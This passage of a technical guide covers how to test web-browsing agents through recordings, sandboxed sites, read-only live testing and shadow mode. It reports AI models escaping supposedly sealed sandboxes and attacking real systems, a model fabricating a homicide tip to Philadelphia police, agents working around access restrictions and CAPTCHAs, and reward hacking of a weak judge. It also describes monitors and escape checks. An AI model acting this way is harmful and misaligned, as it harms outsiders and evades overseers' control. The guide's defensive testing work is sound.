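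Anthropic also restarted the models from chosen points in the records, sometimes after editing the evidence they saw. One model had stopped its attack during the real incident after realising that its target was real, but it continued attacking in most of the re-runs. A single log records only one course of action an agent might have taken, and in this case it made the model look safer than it was.

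In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder cases, including sensitive forms that Claude submitted on real websites. The false tip to the Philadelphia police was one of them. Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) reports that Anthropic said its new tooling blocked every case in the company's report. Anthropic still switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that the tooling reliably catches such behaviour.

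That caution seems right, because engineers who build a safeguard after an incident know what it has to catch, so a perfect score on that incident is weak evidence that it will catch the next one. Anthropic conceded in September that it had not anticipated the three incidents in its pre-release tests, which now cover them. A team should also replay a large number of ordinary sessions, since a guardrail that blocks everything would pass every incident test.

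### Private data in recordings

A recording of the lamp errand contains the customer's name, two addresses and the order history. It may also contain cookies, the small pieces of data a site uses to recognise a signed-in user. Anyone who obtains a HAR file with a working cookie may be able to get into the account without a password. If the developer sends the recorded pages to another company's model, that company also receives the customer's details.

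The safest approach is to record with an invented customer on a test account. Incidents happen to real people, so the team has to remove private data from those recordings afterwards. It can delete cookies and passwords, and replace each name and address with an invented one. The replacements must be the same on every page, or the agent will see one customer's order in another's account and stop. Screenshots are harder to clean than text because names are part of the image. If the team removes session IDs from URLs, the replay program may no longer find the right page.

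Deleting recordings early protects the people in them, but it also destroys evidence. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for incidents and missed a break-in from January 2026. The company discovered it in August and widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. If it had deleted records after 30 days, it would not have found the case. One compromise is to delete ordinary customer sessions quickly and keep a cleaned copy of anything flagged by a monitor or a complaint.

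### Recordings that go stale

A recording stays the same when the live website changes. The shop may move "Change address" into a menu, or start requiring a code sent by text message before it accepts a new address. An agent can then keep a perfect score on pages recorded last year but fail whenever a real customer asks it to change an address.

Dates cause subtler failures. If a task says "choose next Friday" and the page's calendar takes the date from the computer's clock, the right answer changes every week. The developer can store the time of the recording and set the browser's clock to match. Srivastava and colleagues' tasks have an optional field for this time.

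An outdated recording can still be used to compare two versions of an agent on the same pages, but it is a poor predictor of how either will perform on the current site. Developers can date every recording, regularly compare a sample with the live pages, and re-record pages that have changed. Recordings of incidents should be kept longer. If an agent once saved a wrong house number without checking it against the customer's request, replaying that case still tests for the mistake after the shop has redesigned the form.

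## Sandboxed copies of websites

Unlike a recording, a sandboxed copy of an online shop has its own database. If the agent saves a wrong house number, the developer can find the mistake there and undo it with a reset, and no real parcel goes to the wrong address. This makes the sandbox the lowest tier at which a developer can measure how often an agent's writes go wrong. The accuracy of that measurement depends on how closely the copy matches the live site, and the writes are harmless only if the copy is cut off from real systems. During 2026, several AI companies learned that their models had got out of test environments that were supposed to be sealed.

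### One test run, from start to reset

The developer first needs a website that runs on machines under the developer's control. A shop can use its own code. Anyone else can install open-source shop software or write an imitation, perhaps with a coding model, as Chae and colleagues did. The developer then fills the database with invented customers, products and orders, known as *seed data*. A test of the lamp errand might go like this:

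1. A test program starts the imitation shop and loads the seed data, in which the lamp is due to go to the customer's home.
2. The program saves a copy of the database.
3. The agent receives the instruction and a fresh browser. It works until it declares the task finished or reaches a limit on steps or time.
4. The program saves the database again and lists every difference between the two copies.
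5. It compares the differences with the changes that the task called for.
6. It restores the seed data for the next run.

A shop with one customer and one order makes a poor test, because the agent can't pick the wrong order. The seed data should include other orders, preferably some similar ones, such as an order for a second lamp. The records should also be consistent with one another. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks from the research group XLANG Lab, keeps identifiers, dates, amounts and message histories consistent across all the sites and files in a task. If a receipt and a bank statement didn't match by accident, a careful agent might stop to ask and be marked as failing.

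A faulty reset can also produce false passes. If the office address from the last run is still in the database, an agent that does nothing will appear to have completed the task. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, start every run with fresh website data, a fresh browser and a new conversation with the model. Comparing the restored database with the original seed data before the agent starts takes seconds and catches an incomplete reset.

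A sandbox must also fix dates and prices, or the same task will have different answers next month. *REAL*, a 2025 benchmark by Garg, Caples and colleagues, fixes both so that a task runs the same way every time. Its sites can also produce slow responses or errors on request, through settings in the web address. A developer can't ask a real shop to run out of an item for a test, so a sandbox is the practical place to see how the agent responds.

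### Side effects that a success check misses

The simplest way to score the lamp errand is to look up the lamp order and check that it has the office address. Suppose the address form has a box, already ticked, labelled "Use this address for all my orders". The agent types the office address correctly, overlooks the box and clicks "Save". The customer also has a birthday present on its way to the house. The program's list of differences would look like this:

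| Record in the database | Before | After | Should it have changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address on the lamp order | Home | Office | Yes |
| Address on the birthday present | Home | Office | No |
| Default address on the account | Home | Office | No |
| Time of last change to the lamp order | Monday | Tuesday | Doesn't matter |

The agent passes a success check that covers only the first row, but it fails the full comparison because two records the customer never mentioned had changed.

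Yin and colleagues score each task against a list of changes the agent must make and a description of the data it must leave alone. In one task, the agent has to mark all five unread invoice emails as read. An agent that marks only four gets partial credit but fails the task, and one that marks all five plus an unrelated message also fails. Any route to the right end state counts, which avoids offline replay's problem with valid paths that were never recorded.

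A list of forbidden changes covers only the mistakes that somebody thought of, and few people would think of the ticked box. It is safer to protect the whole database and list exceptions, such as the time of the last change or a counter of page views. The list of exceptions needs some tuning at first, because websites change many records by themselves. In Garg and colleagues' design, the program checks the differences against statements written in advance for each task, so it catches an unexpected change only if a statement covers it.

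Comparing copies of the database from before and after a run can miss some of what the agent did. If the agent changes a delivery address and then changes it back, the copies match, even though a real shop might have shipped the parcel in between. A log of every write would show both changes. Emails need a separate record, which a fake mail server can provide by storing messages without delivering them. Opening another customer's order doesn't change the database, so the developer has to check the site's access log for it.

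The agent must also be unable to edit the evidence. Garg and colleagues keep each site's data in the browser's own storage, which makes the sites cheap to run and easy to reset (visiting an address that ends in "/clear" wipes the data). But they also let agents control the browser at a low level and run code inside the page, so an agent could in principle write a finished order straight into storage without using the shop. XLANG Lab looks for such loopholes in its own tasks by reviewing them by hand, having coding agents attack the scoring programs, and reading what test agents did. It also looks for the reverse error, where a program marks correct work wrong because of harmless formatting differences.

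### How existing sandboxes differ

WebArena, which Zhou and colleagues released in 2023, was the model for most later sandboxes. It offered 812 tasks on self-hosted sites, including a shop, a forum and a code-hosting service. The best agent in the original tests completed about 14% of the tasks. WebArena is now mainly of historical interest. Garg and colleagues object that some of its goals are ambiguous or unlike anything people do on the web, and that agents can exploit shortcuts that real sites don't have.

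Later sandboxes vary in design. *From the Wild Web to the Zoo*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, puts several kinds of website on one private network. BreakingWeb, a September 2026 benchmark by Yin and colleagues, uses sites designed to misbehave. On 19 November 2026, Google announced by far the largest sandbox, a "mirror dimension" for agents in its Chrome browser. Europa Press' *Google crea un internet aislado y realista* (2026) describes it as a sealed internet where Google tests and trains its agents.

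| Sandbox | Size | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 812 tasks | Whether agents can complete tasks on self-hosted sites |
| REAL | 11 sites, 112 tasks | Everyday tasks on imitations of well-known sites, such as Amazon and Airbnb |
| The Zoo | Linked email, login, shopping, collaboration and analytics services | Ability and security in tasks that cross several sites |
| BreakingWeb | 7 sites, 519 pairs of tasks | How far success falls when something on the site goes wrong |
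| OSWorld 2.0 | 31 sites, 108 tasks | Long tasks across websites and desktop programs, some of which change partway through |
| Google's mirror dimension | Thousands of simulated sites | Web browsing by Google's own agents |

Links between sites matter because many tasks involve more than one. A shop may email the customer a code before it accepts a new address, so the agent has to open the inbox, find the code and return to the shop. A sandbox without email can't test this, or what happens when the same inbox contains a malicious message. The Zoo includes email and login services, gives the tester full access to the data behind each site, and can reset everything to the same starting state. All the linked services have to be reset together, because if the shop resets and the inbox doesn't, the agent may find an old code and fail for a reason unrelated to its ability.

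A copy can be easier to use than the original website. In REAL, for example, the user is already logged in and there are no CAPTCHAs. This is sensible for comparing models, but it doesn't show developers how an agent handles a login page. The best model in the original 2025 tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed 41% of the tasks, but that figure is a poor guide to current agents.

### When the website misbehaves

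The BreakingWeb results are more recent, and more worrying for anyone deciding whether to allow writes. Yin and colleagues run each task twice, once on the normal site and once with a single realistic problem added, such as a phishing email, a temporary server error or a label that has moved away from its box. The task can still be completed, and the instruction and scoring stay the same, so any drop in success comes from the added problem or from chance.

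The added problems lowered the pass rates of six agents that read the page's code by an average of 22.9 percentage points. The agents used models such as Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with and without these problems, but its pass rate fell from about 72% to 44.5%. People who tried a sample of 140 tasks lost only 10 points on their first attempt.

In 75% of the agents' failures under these conditions, the agent declared the run finished although a required change was missing. The most damaging problem was a page that behaved as if the server had accepted a change when the server had stored nothing. Agents failed 70% of the runs with this problem. In the lamp errand, the agent would tell the customer that the lamp was going to the office, but it would arrive at the house.

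The remedy is to reload the order from the server after saving, because the on-screen message may be wrong. The program that runs the agent can do this check itself, as in OpenAI's badge example. Newer models are already in use and may check their work more often. A developer can test this with little effort by adding a few false "Saved" messages to an existing sandbox.

### Long tasks and partial credit

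OSWorld 2.0 tests whether agents can keep track of long tasks, which take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. To file an expense claim in one task, the agent has to follow a tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through email and a bank's website, and respond to an email that arrives partway through and changes the task. Such changes are easy to add in a sandbox because the developer controls the mail server. Some tasks include a simulated user who can answer the agent's questions, but only from a fixed set of facts.

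XLANG Lab scores the final state against an average of about 27 checkpoints per task. Programs do most of the checking, and judgments by a language model account for 11.5% of the score. The best agent in June 2026, which used Claude Opus 4.8, earned 54.8% of the available credit but completed only 20.6% of the tasks.

Partial credit helps a researcher see progress between versions, but it is much less useful for deciding whether an agent may write to real sites, where half-finished work can be worse than none. An agent that cancels a hotel booking and then fails to make the new one has passed one of two checkpoints and left the traveller without a room. When deciding whether to allow writes, the developer should look at full completion and count the failed runs that left something changed, since a person may need to sort those out, whereas a run that fails without changing anything only takes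 up some of the user's time.

Google's mirror dimension raises a different problem, because the company uses it for both training and testing. An agent that trains on a set of imitation sites can learn their quirks, such as where they all put the account menu, and then score well on tasks that depend on those quirks. This is less likely with thousands of sites than with 11, provided the sites differ from one another. Testing the agent on some sites kept out of training, ideally ones built by a different team with different tools, would show how much of its score comes from familiarity.

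### Success within the rules

Companies that use agents usually have rules about how work gets done. For example, staff may have to ask before deleting a record, or may have to stay out of other customers' accounts. *ST-WebAgentBench*, a benchmark by Levy and colleagues, attaches such rules, or policies, to tasks on business websites. It has 375 tasks and 3,057 policies, about eight per task.

Its main measure is *completion under policy*. A run counts as a success only if the agent completes the task without breaking any applicable policy. The benchmark also reports the plain completion rate. In Levy and colleagues' tests of three agents, the average rate of completion under policy was less than two-thirds of the plain rate.

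A gap of that size can arise even if the agent rarely violates any single policy, because small chances of error add up over eight policies as they do over the steps of a long task. If violations were independent, an agent that respects each policy with probability 0.95 would comply with all eight only about 66% of the time.

The measure weights all violations equally, so skipping a confirmation counts as much as deleting a customer's file. That is fine for a benchmark, but a developer will want to sort violations by their consequences and may decide that one serious violation is enough to keep an agent in the sandbox.

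Comparing databases can't detect all of these violations. If the agent deletes the right record without asking first, the end state is still what the user wanted. The test program therefore also has to check the trajectory to see whether the agent asked before deleting.

### Websites imitated by a language model

Building a working copy of a website takes effort, and some sites are hard to copy at all. A developer can instead use a second language model to simulate the website. The model receives the agent's action and writes the page that the site might have returned. Because this requires no real site or database, a developer can easily test an agent on a simulated bank, police tip line or anything else that a person can describe.

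Anthropic used the same technique in August 2026 to test a model it had deliberately trained to cheat. Another model made up the results of every action, so researchers could watch dangerous behaviour without any real system being within reach. The technique suits this kind of test because what the model tried to do mattered more than whether a particular server would have replied in exactly that way.

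A model that imitates a website is a poor test of whether an agent completes its tasks. If the agent changes a lamp's delivery address to the office, the model has to keep track of the change. Otherwise the next page shows the old address and the agent appears to have failed. The model may also accept an address that a real shop would reject. There is no database to compare before and after the task unless the developer adds one and makes the model use it.

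Small errors add up over a long task here too, and Anthropic's August post gives no accuracy figure for its simulated results. A developer can measure accuracy by sending the same series of actions to a working sandbox and to the model imitating the site, then comparing the pages. Each series should be long, since single pages won't reveal whether the model forgets what happened earlier.

Having a coding model write the website once, as Chae and colleagues did, avoids much of this. The site may contain errors, but they are the same on every run, so the developer can find and fix them, whereas a model imitating a website can make new errors each time. The site's database also retains the data stored in it.

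### Keeping the sandbox sealed

A sandbox protects outsiders only while the agent and the imitation sites can't reach anything real. The agent's browser is the obvious way out of the sandbox. REAL's sites, for example, are hosted at public web addresses, so the browser needs some internet access to visit them. The developer should allow those addresses and block all others.

An agent confined to a copied website can still affect the outside world if the copy is connected to real services. For example, an agent can email strangers if a copied shop still uses the company's real mail server, and a test order can charge a real card if the shop still has a working key for the payment service. The risk is greatest for copies of a company's own site because they start with the real settings. The developer should replace the real keys with test versions and use invented customers so that stray emails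 don't reach real people.

Three incidents in 2026 show that a sandbox can be open to the internet for months without anyone knowing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which the company's Claude models could have obtained internet access. The review found the three incidents, which involved six runs, and the company later tested its monitors on them. The incidents occurred in hacking exercises, but isolation could fail in any sandbox.

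The exercises took place in an environment belonging to Irregular, an outside company that builds security tests. The machines had a live internet connection, although the tests were supposed to run without one. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Irregular was still conducting its own investigation at the time, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

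### Why nobody noticed

An open connection causes no visible fault in a test that doesn't need the internet, whereas blocking a connection that a test does need breaks the test and leads somebody to investigate. Anthropic says that neither company knew about the misconfiguration until the July review. The two affected organisations it had contacted by then hadn't noticed anything either.

Anthropic wrote in August that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Carefully checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped reveal the problem, and so would watching the logs in real time. The company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

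Sampling is likely to miss rare events. If reviewers had read a random 1% of the 141,006 runs, they would have had only about a 6% chance of picking any of the six. The configuration is much easier to check than the transcripts because it is the same for every run in the environment. Trying to open an outside address once from each type of test machine should have exposed the connection before the first exercise.

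The July review relied on AI agents to search for likely cases, and it missed the January break-in. For its wider search, Anthropic first ran a mechanical scan for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan flagged. This order seems better because the scan doesn't depend on a model's judgment about which runs look suspicious.

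A correctly configured sandbox can still have a flaw in its software. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models got out of a test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. Trying an outside address beforehand wouldn't have revealed it, because the connection was closed until the models found a way through. Geller (2026), in *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*, attributes Google's incidents to the same defects in testing environments that had affected OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. By Anthropic's account, though, its own case and OpenAI's had different causes, and they call for different defences. A developer has to confirm that the sandbox blocks outside connections and also test whether a model can get around the block.

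### The checks Anthropic added

The company moved its riskiest internal exercises to stronger isolation and used its own models to look for weaknesses in the software that separates test machines from everything else. It also asked outside testers who work with unreleased models and reduced cyber safeguards to adopt practices including the closed network, the check of settings before each evaluation, and keeping the keys to the model's own service outside the sandbox, where the agent can't take them.

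Before a series of tests, the model examines the sandbox's configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape. People supervise it closely, and it has instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Anthropic recommends running this check without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox, so that a model that escapes the first is still contained. This may be excessive for a small team with a shopping agent, but the team can still have someone try the obvious escape routes by hand.

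Testers also have to confirm that each task can be completed inside the sandbox. When a target is offline or a task is impossible, agents often look for another way to finish. If an imitation shop crashed, for example, a web agent could turn to a real shop with a similar name if it had access to one. In one of the July incidents, the invented company in the exercise had the same name as a real website. Developers can prevent such name clashes by giving imitation sites addresses that end in ".test", an ending that internet standards reserve for testing and that nobody can register.

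Anthropic also now advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". When the old statement turned out to be false, the models had no rule to follow, and they often treated real systems as part of the simulation. The new instruction still applies if the sandbox turns out to have internet access, although a model can disregard it.

The last layer is live monitoring. When Anthropic's classifier detects that a model is trying to escape or has unexpectedly gained internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also scanned recent internal tests of unreleased models. In the tests that used its sandbox software, it found no case of a model breaking through to outside resources. It did find several misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to harm outside the sandbox. A developer who checks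 a sandbox for the first time should probably expect to find misconfigurations too.

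## Live websites in read-only mode

In read-only mode, an agent visits live websites while a program stops it from changing anything on them. Developers use this tier before allowing any writes because live sites fail in ways that no copy reproduces. But read-only access is hard to achieve. In July 2026, an agent told not to buy anything or submit anything destructive still sent the Philadelphia police a false homicide tip. An agent that only reads still uses the site's servers, and the site's owner may never have agreed to the visit.

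### What a copy leaves out

Live websites present agents with problems that a sandbox includes only if its developers thought to add them. A real shop may move the "Change address" option overnight, show some visitors a different menu, or cover the page with a cookie notice. On a slow connection, a button may appear only after the agent has tried to click it.

*OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu et al., 2026) describes a failure that few sandbox builders would plan for. An agent had to find the closest five-star dentist to zip code 98011. It searched a medical directory, set the rating filter correctly and named a dentist listed as 0.2 miles away. It didn't notice that the directory was measuring distances from Quincy, Washington, which has a different zip code. The site had probably guessed the visitor's location, as many live sites do.

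Read-only mode blocks the last step of the lamp errand, so the test can't show whether the shop would have accepted the new address. The task has to end before the write. For example, the developer can ask the agent to open the address form and report what the form requires.

### OpenWebRL

In a June 2026 paper, Yang and colleagues at the University of Illinois and Microsoft trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-4B, by having it practise on live websites. The model first learned to imitate 412 successful attempts by a larger model. It then went through reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns rewards more likely. It made about 54,000 attempts at tasks drawn from a pool of roughly 2,200.

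The agent tried each task five times, and training compared each attempt's score with the average of the five. A successful attempt scored 1 and a failed one usually scored 0. If two attempts succeeded and the other three scored 0, the average was 0.4, so each success was 0.6 above average and each failure was 0.4 below (the method then rescales these differences). This works badly if the website crashes during an attempt, because training then discourages actions that may have been sensible.

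The program around the agent tries to separate the site's failures from the agent's. It retries pages that don't load and sets separate time limits for starting the browser, acting and taking screenshots. It records why each attempt ended, for example because the agent ran out of steps or the machine failed, so that training can leave out attempts that failed for reasons unrelated to the agent. If all five attempts at a task earned the same reward, the program discards them, which removes many tasks whose site was down. Sites that repeatedly fail to load can go on a list of addresses to avoid.

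Each attempt ran in its own container with its own browser, so a crash or a leftover cookie couldn't affect the others. Up to 100 containers ran at once. The containers did not protect the websites from the agent. Most of the paper's examples involve searching and comparing, but two end with goods in a shopping cart (a pair of men's clogs and a black leather sofa). Adding to a cart is a minor write, so the setup was not strictly read-only. Yang and colleagues limited the rate of requests but describe no block on writes. They advise people who deploy the model to require human confirmation or restrict the model to certain sites.

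The table gives the share of tasks completed on three sets of live-web tasks.

| Test | Tasks | Original model | After imitation | After practice on live sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 595 | 52.6% | 60.2% | 74.1% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 32.0% | 47.0% | 67.0% |
| DeepShop (shopping) | 150 | 33.3% | 48.7% | 64.0% |

Practice on live sites improved the model's scores on WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web more than imitation did, and improved its DeepShop score by about the same amount. MolmoWeb-8B, an open agent twice the model's size that learned from more than 278,000 recorded attempts, completed only 35.3% of Online-Mind2Web tasks. The trained model also did about as well as several commercial systems, though those are now old.

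Part of the gain came from short messages that the program sent the agent after each action, for instance that a click had caused no visible navigation or that a box contained different text from what the agent had typed. Without these messages, the success rate fell by five to eight percentage points. Developers can add them to any agent, and they seem most useful on live sites, where buttons often fail silently.

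### What a score on live sites measures

Yang and colleagues obtained the scores in the table with a paid browser service that solves CAPTCHAs and keeps sessions stable. They also inspected 100 failed attempts made without the service. Pages that didn't load, access restrictions, CAPTCHAs and similar obstacles caused 51 of the failures. Poor reasoning or missing knowledge caused 27, and mistakes in clicking or reading the page caused 13. The other 9 came from unclear tasks or mistaken scoring.

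A success rate on live sites partly measures whether the sites block the agent. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks and sites block it on another 20. Its success rate is 60% of all tasks but 75% of the 80 it could attempt. Developers should report both numbers, because excluding blocked tasks would overstate the performance of an agent that gets blocked for clicking too fast.

Scoring is also less certain than in a sandbox, because the developer can't inspect the site's database. In OpenWebRL's training, a second model judged each attempt from the final answer, the list of actions and three recent screenshots. When Yang and colleagues used a weaker model as the judge, the agent earned higher rewards in training but completed far fewer tasks in evaluation, so it had learned to get high scores without doing what the user asked.

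Repeated attempts can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. OpenWebRL's agent succeeded at least once in four tries on over 90% of the tasks. That is useful for searches, where a failed attempt does little harm. But four attempts to order a lamp could result in four lamps being bought, so the developer of an agent that will later write to live sites should look at the single-attempt success rate.

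### Four ways to block writes

The weakest method is to instruct the model not to change anything. This takes a minute to set up and works most of the time with a capable model, but the model may misread a page, follow an injected instruction or meet a case that the rules don't cover. A list of permitted actions, such as "read pages and use search boxes, and submit no other form", leaves fewer gaps than a list of forbidden ones, though the model can still disobey it.

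A filter on browser actions checks each proposed action before the browser carries it out, so it doesn't rely on the model following instructions. A very strict filter would allow only scrolling, going back and clicking on links, but then the agent couldn't search. A looser filter has to judge individual clicks. The model often gives only a screen position, so the filter has to look up which button is there, as OpenWebRL's program does for its feedback messages. It then has to predict what the button will do, with the same difficulties as any classifier that makes such predictions.

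This filter also misses writes caused by actions that look harmless. Some forms save each box as the user fills it in, before anyone clicks "Save". The program must check every action separately, because some models output several at a time. OpenWebRL's agent could click on a search box, type and press Enter in a single reply. On an address form, the same sequence might save the address.

A filter on network requests catches many of these cases, since the browser has to send something to the site's server before anything there can change. The filter usually allows only requests that use a safe HTTP method such as GET, whether they come from clicks, key presses or scripts on the page. This rule fails on sites like Backpack, where a GET request could delete a page. It also breaks sites that use POST for searches or to load ordinary content, so the developer has to add exceptions for each site,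 and each exception may let a write through.

A filter that checks only HTTP methods would also let the agent write to a shop's staff through support chat. These chats often use a WebSocket, a connection that starts with a GET request and then stays open, and the messages sent over it have no HTTP method. If the filter runs inside the browser, it also misses requests from the agent's other tools, such as a command line. Traffic is encrypted by the time it reaches a filter outside the browser, so the developer has to set up that filter to decrypt requests before it can check their methods.

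The strongest way to keep an agent read-only is to give it a fresh browser with no saved logins, payment cards or email access. A shop won't change an order for a visitor who hasn't signed in, so the order is protected even if the agent tries to change it and every filter fails. The agent can still submit contact forms, sign up for newsletters and add items to a basket, because sites allow these without a login. It also can't read pages that require one, such as a customer's existing orders.

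Some business software offers view-only accounts, which solve this problem well because the site itself blocks writes. A shop testing an agent on its own website can create one. On someone else's shop, a person can sign in to a test account with no saved card, switch on the network filter and then hand the browser to the agent.

Developers should test whichever methods they combine before the agent visits anyone else's site. They can put a form on their own server and try to submit it from the agent's browser by clicking, by pressing Enter and through a script. If any submission reaches the server, the block is incomplete.

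### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invented example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send the Philadelphia police information about unsolved killings. The model filled in and submitted the tip form for one of the cases.

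Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, which began, "I may have information regarding this case." The model claimed to have seen someone matching the description near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. It had made this up, and Anthropic pointed out that the page did not describe the perpetrator.

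The model's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, buying things, giving out personal data and making destructive submissions, but did not rule out submitting forms altogether. A false witness statement is arguably destructive, since it can waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person. But the model had to infer that from the word "destructive", while its main instruction was to find something to do on the page.

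Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the company then shut down the testing process responsible and added a validation step for future tests. It told the police on 7 October and met them the next day. Anthropic and the police made the incident public on 9 October.

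The police had not known about the tip until they searched the website's records and found it there, flagged by the site as spam. It never reached the Real-Time Crime Center, which would have vetted it, and there was no sign that anyone had breached police systems. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". It said its safeguards had limited the impact but did not make it less serious for an AI system to pose as a person with knowledge of a homicide. The department also called on technology companies to take all appropriate steps to keep their systems from sending false information to law enforcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

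Anthropic published its account in a report that also covered other unintended behaviour, including Claude working around access restrictions. Some of the cases involved US government websites. The company said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins it had reported earlier. It notified each government agency involved, briefed the White House, and turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations for the time being.

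Both sides have a point about severity. The tip did little harm because the site's spam filter caught it, but a more convincing message might have got through. The filter probably also helped hide the error, because no detective followed up the tip and complained. If an agent made many writes, losses would accumulate during a ten-week delay.

Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour in the report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task, and said it was changing its training to make misbehaviour less likely. The false tip doesn't fit that description well. The model met no obstacle, and submitting the form was a plausible way to carry out its assignment, so training it to stop at obstacles would not have helped.

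Withholding accounts wouldn't have helped either, because the form was open to the public. A filter on browser actions would have worked only if it had classified the submit button as a write. A network filter that blocked POST requests would probably have stopped the tip, since most forms of this kind use POST. The developers could also have generated the list of tasks first, then had a person or a second program review it and delete "submit a tip about this homicide" before any agent opened the page.

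### What site owners can ask of agents

An agent that changes nothing on a website still adds load to its servers. OpenWebRL's 54,000 attempts, at about ten steps each, come to roughly half a million actions, and a single click can trigger dozens of requests. A large retailer wouldn't notice its share of this traffic, but a small museum might, especially if 100 browsers opened its events page at once.

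Website owners can use robots.txt, a text file at the top level of a site, to ask crawlers, programs that fetch pages automatically, to stay out of parts of the site. The rules can apply to particular crawlers or to all of them. For example, a shop could ask all crawlers not to visit addresses that begin with "/checkout". The convention began in the 1990s and became a formal standard, RFC 9309, in 2022.

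A robots.txt file is only a request, because RFC 9309 states that its rules do not control access, and a crawler that ignores them can still fetch the pages. The rules apply to addresses, not kinds of action, so a site owner can't use them to let an agent read a page but forbid it to submit the form there. People disagree about whether robots.txt applies to an agent that opens one page at a user's request. An agent in a training run visits thousands of pages with no user waiting for an answer, so it resembles a crawler and should follow the file.

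A site's terms of use can be more specific, for instance by banning automated access altogether. An agent can visit hundreds of sites in a day, and nobody is likely to read all their terms beforehand, but a developer who tests on a short, fixed list of sites can read the terms of each one.

Site owners also need to know which visitors are agents. Browsers send a line of text that names the software, and a developer can add the agent's name and a contact address. Anyone can copy that text, so some developers also sign their requests cryptographically, which lets the site check who sent them. With such identification, police in Philadelphia could have traced the tip to Anthropic in July. However, a site may block a declared agent or show it different pages, which makes the test less realistic.

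### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most important court case on this question concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet has an optional assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. It sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to navigate. In March 2026, Amazon won a preliminary injunction (a temporary court order) that kept the assistant out of Amazon accounts.

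The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, threw out the order against Perplexity's shopping assistant on 4 August. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the decision depended on who "accesses" Amazon's computers, because the federal hacking law applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges decided that the user accesses them and that the assistant is a tool. Perplexity's servers only receive screenshots and send instructions, which by itself does not count as accessing Amazon's servers. Amazon's claim under California law failed for the same reason.

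Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September, the court left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case continues because the appeals court sent it back to the lower court. Amazon can still set rules for its site through its terms of use.

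The ruling offers little reassurance to developers who train agents on live sites. It covers an agent that runs on a customer's own computer and does what the customer asked. A training run has no customer, and the browsers run on the developer's machines, so by the court's reasoning the developer could well be the one accessing the site.

### Practising without the owner's agreement

The main argument for letting agents practise on live websites without the owners' permission is that it prevents worse mistakes later. People will send agents to these sites anyway, and an agent that has never seen a real cookie notice will make more errors with real customers. Asking every owner first is also impractical. Online-Mind2Web covers 136 websites, and many of their owners would never reply. Those who agreed would probably have sites that already work well with agents, so the results would be too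 optimistic. A few hundred visits to public pages at human speed would also hardly burden anybody.

The argument against read-only testing on live websites is that the developer gets the benefit while the site's owner bears the harm. Agents' visits add to the server's load and distort the shop's figures. A shop might order more lamps because it mistook hundreds of agent visits for customer interest, and an advertiser may pay for each click an agent makes. A mistake can also affect people far from the test, as it did in Philadelphia.

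Bypassing a CAPTCHA is harder to excuse than sending an agent to a site whose owner has never mentioned agents and may not mind them. An owner who adds a CAPTCHA to keep programs out has refused them access, and a developer who pays a service to solve it is overriding that refusal, even if the agent only reads.

If training rewards an agent only for finishing tasks, it also rewards the agent for finding a way past a block. Yang and colleagues warn that more capable agents make it easier to get around bot detection. During their training, the share of steps in which the model discussed CAPTCHAs and similar obstacles rose from about 14% to 24%. This rise doesn't show that the model got around more obstacles, and recognising them may help an agent give up sooner. But developers should check whether training rewards recognising obstacles or getting around them, since Anthropic blamed persistence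 for most of the cases in its report.

Going ahead without permission is much easier to justify for a short test than for training. One run through Online-Mind2Web takes 300 attempts, while OpenWebRL's training took 180 times as many. Developers can do most of the training on recreated sites and use live sites only for a final test. During that test, the agent should identify itself, follow robots.txt, keep to a human pace and stop at any CAPTCHA. Developers should exclude police, emergency and medical sites unless the owners have agreed in writing.

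For longer tests, finding even a few site owners who will agree to the test is worthwhile, because they can search their server logs for writes that the developer's filter missed. The developer has no other reliable way to find those writes.

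## Shadow mode

In shadow mode, an agent works on a live case and proposes a write, which a program records but doesn't carry out. This shows what the agent would have written, which read-only mode can't do. A person does the real work, so the developer can compare the proposal with what that person did. But the site never receives the agent's write, so the developer can't see how the site would have responded. People also make mistakes, so an agent that matches them may still be wrong.

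### How one case runs

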